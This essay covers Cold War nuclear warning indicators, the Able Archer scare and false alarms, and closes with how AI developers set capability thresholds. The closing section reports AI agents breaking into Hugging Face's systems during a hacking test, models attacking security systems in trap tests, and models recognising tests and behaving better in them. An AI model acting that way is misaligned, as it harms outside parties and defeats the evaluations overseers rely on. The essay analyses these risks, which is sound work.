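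Miles interprets the alert partly as a message to Washington that Soviet forces were ready, but such a message works only if the other side notices it. The board found that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps in secret, and the Americans did not learn of the 4th Air Army's alert in Poland until weeks later. This secrecy makes the alert look more like a precaution than a display.

A general who thought the chance of an attack was only one in a hundred might still think it sensible to arm one squadron in each regiment. The alert is therefore fairly strong evidence that some Soviet commanders considered the danger worth guarding against, but not that they expected an attack. The evidence suggests that the political leaders were anxious about the United States in general rather than alarmed by this exercise. State Department historians are more cautious still, writing in an *Editorial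 Note* to a volume of documents on the period that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted" differently from previous years, but that the reason "remains unclear".

### Did RYaN cause the alert?

Gordievsky is the main source for a connection between RYaN and the exercise. According to Perroots, Gordievsky told his debriefers that KGB officers in Moscow had decided by March 1983 that Able Archer would be excellent cover for an attack. He also said they predicted that the West would strike from State Orange, one of NATO's levels of alert. Perroots recalled that NATO forces reached that level, in simulation, soon after the exercise began. If Gordievsky was right, the exercise closely matched what the KGB was waiting for.

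His telegram is unlikely to have played any part in starting the alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board dates some of the Soviet preparations from 20 October, and the air units went on alert on 2 November. Moscow sent the telegram asking officers abroad for information about a week later, on 8 or 9 November. The American alert mentioned in the telegram may have been a response to the bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut on 23 October, which gave bases elsewhere good reason to tighten their security.

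No copy of the telegram has turned up. Miles adds that KGB officers then in Washington did not remember seeing it, but this is weak evidence if Moscow sent it to Western Europe, as the board says. The historian Mark Kramer suggests that Gordievsky misinterpreted reports of unfounded rumours about the exercise. Gordievsky also knew nothing about the air force alert, as Perroots emphasised. Gordievsky's account is therefore a separate sign of Soviet concern, but he could not have known whether the KGB's warnings had led to the alert.

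Miles mainly argues that RYaN was still only a research project, as Kryuchkov had admitted to the East Germans a month before the exercise. The KGB had no agreed set of indicators or weights, so it could hardly have reached a total that meant war. Miles therefore makes a good case that no automatic alarm went off.

His argument does not rule out a looser influence, because KGB stations had been sending reports for RYaN long before the catalogue existed. Gordievsky thought that some of London's reports from the summer of 1983 might have added to the alarm in Moscow, and reports could worry leaders without being formally scored. In March 1984, KGB headquarters praised the London station for its reporting and described an item about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. This shows that the KGB took some weak signs seriously, but the alert had come from the air force.

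Soviet military habits could explain the alert without RYaN. In Warsaw Pact exercises about a surprise attack, NATO always launched its attack from a large manoeuvre, before its forces were fully ready, and Soviet plans for a pre-emptive attack assumed much the same. An officer trained on that scenario would have been wary during a big NATO exercise whatever the KGB reported. In October the 4th Air Army had received orders to arm its aircraft faster, with limits of 25 minutes for one nuclear weapon and 40 minutes for two. Some of what the Americans detected in November may have been further practice at this.

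On present evidence, the list probably did not set off the alert. RYaN's reports may have added to the general suspicion in Moscow, but nobody has found a document connecting them with Kutakhov's order.

### What the American warning system missed

American indicators were supposed to reveal what the Soviet air force was doing, but Perroots wrote that the warning system never reflected the alert. One reason was that, for secrecy, the most sensitive intercepted messages were not sent electronically to the Tactical Fusion Center at Boerfink, the American intelligence centre in West Germany that needed them. Perroots had read about the alert himself, but the information had not reached the system that tracked the indicators. He later corrected this.

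The halt in flying went undetected for a different reason. Perroots counted Thursday and Friday, 3 and 4 November, as the first two days without flights. A weekend followed, and Monday 7 November was the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, a Soviet public holiday. He wrote that analysts could have explained the absence of flying on each day. The system did not raise a warning until about 9 November, when an overhead photograph showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. By then the halt had lasted about a week, and this was still the only indicator to appear.

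An example with invented figures shows how the calendar hid the halt in Soviet flights. Suppose that bad weather or maintenance grounds Soviet aircraft for all of Thursday and Friday in one week out of ten. Two days without flights would then be ten times as likely during a secret halt as in a normal week, which is useful evidence. But if the aircraft never fly at weekends or on holidays, three more days without flights, over a weekend and a Monday holiday, add no evidence of a halt.

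The exercise also hid the signs by giving analysts an innocent explanation for whatever they did see. When Soviet listening units failed to return to barracks after the earlier autumn manoeuvres, the Americans could attribute this to the great interest they expected the Soviets to take in Able Archer. They could explain armed aircraft the same way. This explanation was probably correct, but analysts could not tell from it whether the Soviet air force was merely observing the exercise or preparing for it to turn into a war.

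A memorandum replying to Perroots, which the *Editorial Note* reproduces, contradicts him on one point. Its writers, a CIA analyst of Soviet affairs and the head of the National Warning Staff, said that the Defense Department's indicator system had shown Soviet air units in Poland and East Germany on high alert. Censors have removed the lines that follow, so the evidence for this claim is unclear. The writers may have been counting the late indicator, or information that arrived after the event. Perroots's account is easier to believe for Poland, since the report on the 4th Air Army did not come out until December.

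American double agents could tell from their Warsaw Pact handlers' questions that those services had begun looking for different things, but the advisory board found that nobody had linked this to the national warning system's list of key indicators. The FBI also noticed that Czechoslovak intelligence was searching harder for signs of war in 1983 and 1984, but its observations did not reach the agencies' joint analysis. An enemy that looks for signs of an attack may fear one, and this would have been useful to know before NATO rehearsed a nuclear war.

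Perroots had very little of this information when he had to give advice. After reading the report on 5 November, he told General Billy Minter, the commander of American air forces in Europe, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in response to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots answered that they would watch carefully, but there was not enough evidence to justify raising it. He considered the exercise harmless and routine, and felt no more tension in Europe than usual. He did not know about the alert in Poland or the preparations to use nuclear weapons there, and he learned about RYaN only after Gordievsky's defection in 1985.

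The board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He was not sure what he would have recommended if he had known what else Soviet forces were doing. The gaps in the warning system may have helped him to stay calm. If every indicator had worked, Minter would have heard that Soviet crews were arming aircraft, moving nuclear weapons and grounding the rest of the air force. These accurate reports would have made a strong case for an American alert, even though the Soviet measures were most likely defensive. More complete reporting would have improved the decision only if somebody had also explained what the Soviet commanders were afraid of.

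Perroots spent the next six months urging colleagues to take the episode seriously. He suggested moving the exercise away from 7 November because he thought no warning system could cope with an exercise and a holiday in the same week. The idea was practical, since NATO controlled the date of the exercise, and moving it would have given analysts an ordinary working week to compare Soviet behaviour against.

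### Was war close?

There is no evidence that Soviet leaders considered attacking first in November 1983. Miles reports that some missile bases raised their alert level and practised launches, but never came near the readiness needed for war. Officers in the launch bunkers heard that the holiday had raised the risk of attack, with no mention of Able Archer. A pre-emptive strike would also have required the Politburo, which does not seem to have discussed the exercise. The advisory board thought that some Soviet forces were "preparing to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike, but could not tell which. The difference is important because a counterattack would have come only after NATO had fired.

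War might also have started through a series of unplanned reactions. Perroots asked what would have happened if the Americans had put their own forces on alert. Miles describes him as increasingly convinced that the world had narrowly escaped a war, but Perroots was more guarded in his letter, writing that he did not know "how close to war we came or even if that was a possibility". The letter became public only in February 2021, as the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reported, some months after Miles's article appeared.

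Some of the evidence is still secret. In his exchange with Barrass, Jones points out that censors have removed many of the Soviet military measures from the advisory board's report, and that Britain has not released its fullest study. He thinks the missing pages may show that the danger was greater than anyone now realises. Barrass, who studied the subject closely while he sat on the British committee, replies that the British study contains nothing new to support Jones. He also doubts that the gaps in the American report hide anything important. His committee role gives his opinion some weight, but other historians cannot check it.

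The peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how stable relations were in 1983. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, asks how volatile relations were that year and how strong a provocation Able Archer was. If Soviet analysts knew the script and recognised the exercise, the provocation was weak, and the outcome does not show what a stronger one might have done.

Torigian thinks that an earlier false alarm may be more revealing. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the report was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement immediately. The details are still disputed, but Miles sees the episode as evidence that Soviet officers did not seriously expect an American attack. If so, they weighed the alarm against how unlikely an attack was, which is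 the correct way to treat a single warning of a rare event.

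## How one side's precautions become the other side's warning signs

In November 1983 Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet air alert. If he had advised raising it, American crews in Europe would have started arming aircraft within days of the Soviet crews doing so. KGB officers had orders to report such signs.

When two governments watch each other using indicator lists, each one's precautions can keep setting off the other's warnings. One government sees a worrying sign and raises its readiness. The other government's observers are watching for such a rise, so they report it, and their commanders take precautions too. Those precautions are on the first government's list, so they seem to confirm its original fear.

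### One round

Suppose the Soviet army starts an unusually large exercise near the West German border, purely for training. Because exercises came before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, NATO commanders put extra guards on their bases and cancel leave, and NATO governments keep their crisis centres staffed all night. The KGB catalogue has entries for all three precautions. It lists guards and leave twice, once for American forces and once for the other allies, so Soviet observers could report five warning signs.

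Soviet commanders then arm some of their aircraft and stop routine flights, two signs that American analysts watch for. Western governments grow nervous and call home the officers they had sent to observe the exercise. The catalogue lists the sudden departure of Western observers, so the recall gives Moscow another warning sign. NATO also loses the people who could best have told it that the exercise was harmless.

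Every report in this round is accurate, and nobody is planning an attack. The analysts err by judging each sign by how often it appears in an ordinary month. If NATO cancels leave before 90 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of ordinary months, a leave ban is 18 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary month, a likelihood ratio of 18. But if NATO also cancels leave 90 per cent of the time when Soviet forces go on alert, a ban during a Soviet alert is equally likely whether or not NATO is planning an attack. The ratio is then 1, and the ban is no evidence of an attack.

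An analyst can make that correction only if he knows what his own side's forces have been doing. The KGB catalogue has no place to record this, and the Watch Committee in Washington often could not find out.

### Why defence looks like attack

A government that fears an attack will want to protect its forces and leaders, and so will a government that is about to attack, because it expects retaliation. Either might move bombers away from their usual airfields, send submarines to sea and take ministers to a bunker. This is part of a wider problem that political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer can make its rivals feel less safe.

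The KGB and the Stasi decided that NATO could also use its crisis procedures to prepare an attack. This was reasonable, since allies planning an attack together would have to consult. But it meant that Moscow could count almost anything NATO did to handle a crisis as preparation for war.

The way the KGB refined its list may have added to the problem. In August 1984 a visiting KGB general, Shapkin, told the East Germans that the services should use what they learned from the enemy's crisis management to improve their indicators, according to the record in Schaefer and colleagues' collection. None of the crises they could study had ended in a nuclear attack, so indicators drawn from them would have described how Western governments behaved when they were worried.

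### Interacting alerts

Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, compares the danger to the summer of 1914 in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. The European powers' mobilisation plans interlocked, so each country's mobilisation set off the next. The armies did what their governments had designed them to do, with no accidents in the usual sense. Bracken likens the alerts to ratchets that could move Europe towards war but not back.

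He thought the superpowers had built a faster version of the same arrangement. Their warning sensors, headquarters and weapons had become "tightly coupled", meaning that a small disturbance in one part could quickly affect all the others. Each side's sensors also monitored the other's forces, and even its warning system, so in some respects the two arsenals had become one.

Bracken did not think that every alert would escalate. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The Americans raised the alert at several bomber bases and moved some aircraft elsewhere, partly to show Moscow they had noticed. The submarines soon withdrew. Each side could see that the other had made only one move and that the rest of its forces had stayed quiet.

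He worried more about several things happening at once during a crisis. On the night of 5 November 1956, with fighting in both Hungary and Egypt, the American command in Europe received four alarming reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. These four unrelated events could have looked like one plan, whereas the danger with Able Archer was that analysts would count one exercise as many separate signs.

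*The Limits of Safety*, a history by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, describes how alerts can cause false alarms inside the forces that carry them out. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The extra guards and armed aircraft were precautions, but together they created a new way for an accident to be mistaken for war.

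Governments have also raised alerts because they wanted the other side to notice. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes American leaders' "almost reflexive reliance" on displays of force in the 1950s and early 1960s. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War, according to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert*. A leader who raises an alert to send a message can't control how the other side's analysts will interpret it.

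### The alert of October 1973

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is a test of Bracken's theory, because a witness has described how Soviet leaders responded to an American alert. On 24 October, with Israeli forces surrounding an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Nixon. He said the Soviet Union might send in troops alone if the Americans would not cooperate, according to the summary of the letter in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*. The CIA had also detected a Soviet ship that it suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, according to JTA, a news agency.

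Late that evening Henry Kissinger and other senior officials raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, a readiness level above the normal peacetime one. Accounts differ on Nixon's role. In a passage quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he recalled telling his chief of staff that Washington needed "even the shock of a military alert". But Kissinger wrote that the chief of staff had refused to wake Nixon. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the White House ordered the alert hoping to avoid war.

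*Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, in the Christian Science Monitor, is by a Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended the Politburo meeting after the alert. Soviet intelligence had reported the alert very quickly. Brezhnev was indignant and could not see how the Americans had found a threat in a letter he thought emphasised joint action. Yuri Andropov, the KGB head, said Moscow should have answered "mobilization with mobilization". The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men.

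Brezhnev then asked whether they might simply not respond. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of his colleagues agreed. Grechko himself admitted the army was not ready for immediate action. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, was sure the United States would not start a war. Brezhnev was also due to speak soon at a peace congress in Moscow with more than 3,000 delegates.

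The early steps of the loop happened much as Bracken's theory predicts. Washington read a Soviet message as a threat, Moscow detected the American response within hours, and some Soviet leaders wanted to match it. The loop stopped because the Politburo chose not to respond with an alert of its own. This account comes from one man writing twenty years later, but it fits the fact that no Soviet counter-alert followed. It also suggests that leaders are least likely to continue the loop when they consider an attack very unlikely, as Kosygin did. Andropov, who had favoured matching the Americans, was running the country ten years later.

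### When a sensor fails during an alert

Bruce Blair warned that in a tense period, one false sensor reading could be enough to convince NORAD of an attack. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that Soviet and Russian procedures also required less evidence in a crisis, when radar data alone could produce a "missile attack" signal.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks and falsely reports an attack on one day in 100, which gives its reports a likelihood ratio of 95. If the chance of an attack on a calm day is one in 300,000, a report raises it to about 0.03 per cent, and the duty officer should look for a fault. If analysts have instead seen enough signs on their indicator list to put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100, the same report raises it to 49 per cent.

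If most of those signs were reactions to the analysts' own alert, the true chance before the report might have been only one in 10,000, and the report should have raised it to less than 1 per cent. The sensor is equally unreliable in all three cases, so the results differ only because of what the analysts already believed.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern was unmistakably an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Bracken blames an operator's mistake, and the National Security Archive blames routine testing of an overworked computer system. The two explanations are compatible, since simulated data had got into the live system. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and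 missile and submarine bases went on higher alert. By most accounts the alarm lasted six to eight minutes. It ended after officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

On 3 June 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a false warning of missiles from Soviet submarines. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left Hawaii. Officers called off the alarm within minutes because the numbers on the screens kept changing, different headquarters saw different things, and the sensors showed no attack. Three days later the computers produced almost the same false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines, but this time officers did not need to call a threat assessment conference, the second stage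 of the American warning process.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite system that had entered service only nine months earlier. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the system's software misread a signal in difficult lighting and reported one missile launch, then several more a few minutes later. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the visual picture showed no missiles. Petrov also reasoned that a sudden attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm.

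On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from northern Norway. It was a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere, much larger than earlier rockets from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. The rocket flew towards the North Pole, away from any Russian target, and the alarm ended without a launch order. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for communicating with the military leadership in an attack. Podvig doubts this and cites evidence that somebody demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

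### From a false alarm to a launch

Several things would have to go wrong before a false alarm could end in a nuclear launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, set them out in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a disaster. In the American system, the main sequence is:

1. A sensor or computer reports an attack that is not happening.
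2. A second sensor seems to confirm it or, during a crisis, nobody can explain the first report in time.
3. NORAD judges the warning serious enough to bring in the president.
4. Nobody finds the error before the time for a decision runs out.
5. The president orders a launch instead of waiting to see whether any missiles arrive.

A missile fired from the other side's territory leaves about half an hour to respond, while one fired from a nearby submarine leaves almost no time. In another false alarm, William Odom, a White House military aide, received a call about a missile launched off Oregon. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

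The Soviet system had another barrier to a mistaken launch. According to Podvig, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leaders sent a preliminary command. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for the launch order. A false alarm produces no explosions, so Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 was "somewhat exaggerated". But the system could technically have launched on warning alone, and Russia's published doctrine has mentioned that option since 2020.

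Barrett and colleagues also estimated how often the whole sequence might occur. They assumed that false alarms had continued at the American rates of 1977 to 1983 and that Russian systems worked much like American ones. They took one crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed each would last 13 to 30 days. Their median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance each year that one side would launch in response to a false alarm, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe such an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent.

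These figures depend heavily on a guess about whether a leader would launch after a false alarm. Nobody ever has, and the researchers knew of no leader who had faced that decision in a crisis. They therefore allowed the probability of a launch to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. For calm periods, they counted the Norwegian rocket as one occasion when a leader held back, which lowered the average to 33 per cent. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never faced such a decision, removing the case would raise the estimate.

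The model's averages also imply that more than one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. This seems high, although the Cuban missile crisis is the only crisis of that severity to compare it with. However, the model assumes that crises arrive at random and leaves out escalation within them, so it does not include interacting alerts. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated a similar annual risk, about 1 per cent for nuclear war from all causes, but this is only partly an independent check because Barrett and colleagues used his estimate of how often crises happen. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive and ranging "from zero to certainty".

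### Good safeguards or good luck?

Every known false alarm has ended without a launch, and people who trust the safeguards can cite more than the four famous cases. In the mid-1970s, Podvig reports, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Crews at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran training data to show a party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody started the launch procedure.

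After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, told President Carter to expect another one but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Even Bracken thought that redundancy had made a single failure much less likely to start a war than it had been 25 years earlier.

Other writers give luck more of the credit. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2025) defines nuclear luck as something outside anyone's plan that stops an error from escalating into catastrophe after it has slipped past the safeguards. On this view, nobody can calculate such luck as a risk, so a record of survival does not show that the system is under control. These cases are hard to interpret because the same incident can be evidence that the safeguards caught an error or that they nearly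 failed to. Sagan calls this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls" (quoted by the Hudson Institute).

The record is also too short to settle the question. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war would be statistically compatible with an annual risk of up to 8 per cent. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of getting through those years without such a war would have been about 69 per cent.

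Human doubt probably stopped several of these alarms, so it deserves more credit than luck alone. But it depended on circumstances, since Petrov and his colleagues knew their equipment was unreliable and did not expect a sudden attack. More dependable sensors would produce fewer false alarms, but officers might be slower to question the ones that occurred. There is also little evidence about human doubt from acute crises. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban crisis, an American radar station reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. A test tape had caused the report, and in Sagan's account NORAD learned that it was false only after the expected time of impact had passed without an explosion.

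### Notice, observers and direct lines

One remedy is to give commanders fewer precautions to take. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) wants the United States to take its land-based missiles off high alert and remove rapid launch from its war plans. Removing rapid launch matters because a government that kept the option might put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, and the other side would be watching for that. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the median yearly risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. But each side would need a way to check that the other had moved its submarines.

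Governments can also explain their activities in advance. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual. But one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so American officers called a threat assessment conference, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Since 1988 an agreement has required both countries to announce the launch and impact areas of such missiles at least a day ahead. A notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, as the case of the Norwegian rocket shows. Norway changed its procedures afterwards.

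Advance notice of an exercise is hard to rely on, because an attacker could use an announced exercise as cover. Inviting foreign observers helps, since they can see whether troops are preparing to fight. Under the Helsinki agreement of 1975, European and North American states were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. Command-post exercises such as Able Archer moved too few soldiers to meet that threshold, and observers in the field could not have followed their radio messages.

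A direct line between leaders lets one of them ask what the other is doing and get an explanation quickly, but the one asking still has to believe it. Moscow and Washington set up such a line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Brezhnev used it in October 1973 to protest Israeli violations of the ceasefire, according to the National Security Archive, but within days the Americans misunderstood a letter from him and raised their alert.

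Several of the narrower agreements between Moscow and Washington have outlasted the larger treaties.

| Agreement | What it provides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line, 1963 | Urgent messages between the two leaders | No end date |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Rules to stop ships and aircraft from provoking each other | Renews automatically |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Offices that exchange official notices around the clock | No end date |
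| Missile launches, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | No end date; both governments said in 2023 that they would keep to it |
| Strategic exercises, 1989 | Two weeks' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year | No end date; Washington said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | Notice of large land exercises in Europe, with observers | Russia stopped sharing its military data in 2023 |
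| New START, 2010 | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons, with inspections and notices | Expired in February 2026 |

An agreement can remain in force without being much use in a crisis. In November 2024 a Kremlin spokesman said that the special line between the two presidents was not in use. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would sit together and compare data on missile launches, but it never opened. Such a centre might have helped with an alarm like the one in 1995.

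## Preset danger signs for catastrophic AI threats

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write down danger signs in advance, and some strategists want governments to watch for such signs in rival countries. The history of nuclear warning is a better guide for governments watching rivals than for companies checking their own models. A developer can examine its model directly, and a false alarm usually causes some delay. A government watching a foreign laboratory has to work from outside, as the KGB did, and might respond to a false alarm with an attack.

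### Thresholds, tests and promises

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described the underlying promise that a company will have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and will delay the model if those protections are missing. The company also needs tests to find out what the model can do. In warning-intelligence terms, the threshold is the indicator and a worrying test result is an indication.

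OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At a "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model that can break into well-defended computers could do damage before release if thieves stole it or it acted without permission.

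Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, has a similar structure. In a blog post it has since updated, Google DeepMind (2025) calls its core tests "early-warning evaluations" and says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

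Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved away from preset responses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy matched levels of capability to levels of protection, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of this voluntary policy that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July as version 3.4, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review. The change is a little like the British preference for regular written assessments over checklists. A risk report can cover a danger that nobody named in advance, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has broken a promise.

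METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in only eight. The policies began as private promises, but GovAI notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

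### "We cannot rule out"

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, from the first results and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Earlier OpenAI models had reached the High threshold, but none had reached Critical.

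A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI did not yet know whether Astra could do either, but the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, where the model takes actions instead of only answering questions.

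Over the next three weeks the evidence became stronger. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Two days later the company released it with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

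OpenAI later judged that the alarm of 7 August was not false. The alarm correctly identified an ability, but that does not show that a catastrophe would have followed. Nobody knows whether criminals would have used an unprotected Astra to do severe harm, because OpenAI did not release one. A safeguard that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Cold War analysts had the same difficulty with crises that faded.

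An earlier case is harder to classify. Under a previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone making biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

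If further tests had shown that Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards would have been unnecessary, but Anthropic would still have been right to say that it could not rule out the danger. A rule that requires safeguards whenever danger cannot be ruled out produces some unnecessary precautions by design. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing it without protection would then do ten times as much harm as a month's delay. The expected harm from releasing it is twice the harm from the delay, so the company should wait, even though four out of five such delays would prove unnecessary.

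OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watched. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The threshold accounts for only part of this, because the pause was also a response to an incident a few weeks earlier, when AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

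The Hugging Face incident looks more like a missed warning. It happened before OpenAI had judged any model to be Critical, and Astra was not involved. The company's monitoring focused on the activities it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models used tools. The threshold measured what a model could do, but the incident also depended on how the agents chose to pass the test and what they could access. OpenAI has since said it will revise its framework.

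### Tests that go stale

A test can stop being informative when models become too good at it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems had to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its existing tests could measure. Once every new model gets full marks, the next large improvement will not show in the scores, so a threshold tied to them can no longer give warning.

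Leaked answers cause the opposite error, because a model that has memorised them will seem more dangerous than it is. OpenAI could check for this within weeks by writing new questions, whereas Grabo's colleagues had to wait for the next crisis to learn whether an indicator worked.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 80 per cent of tests and a safe one never does. A clean result then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a fifth of what they were. If the dangerous model recognises half the tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 40 per cent, and a clean result cuts the odds only to three-fifths. Running more tests of the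 same kind may add little, because a model that recognised one is likely to recognise the others.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps for its models by giving them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits better training and may well be right, but a model that had learned to spot traps would also have made no attempts. The company therefore has good reason to keep monitoring Astra in real use.

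### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a single yardstick that would not depend on a list of dangerous abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

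perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For example, if a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call loss.

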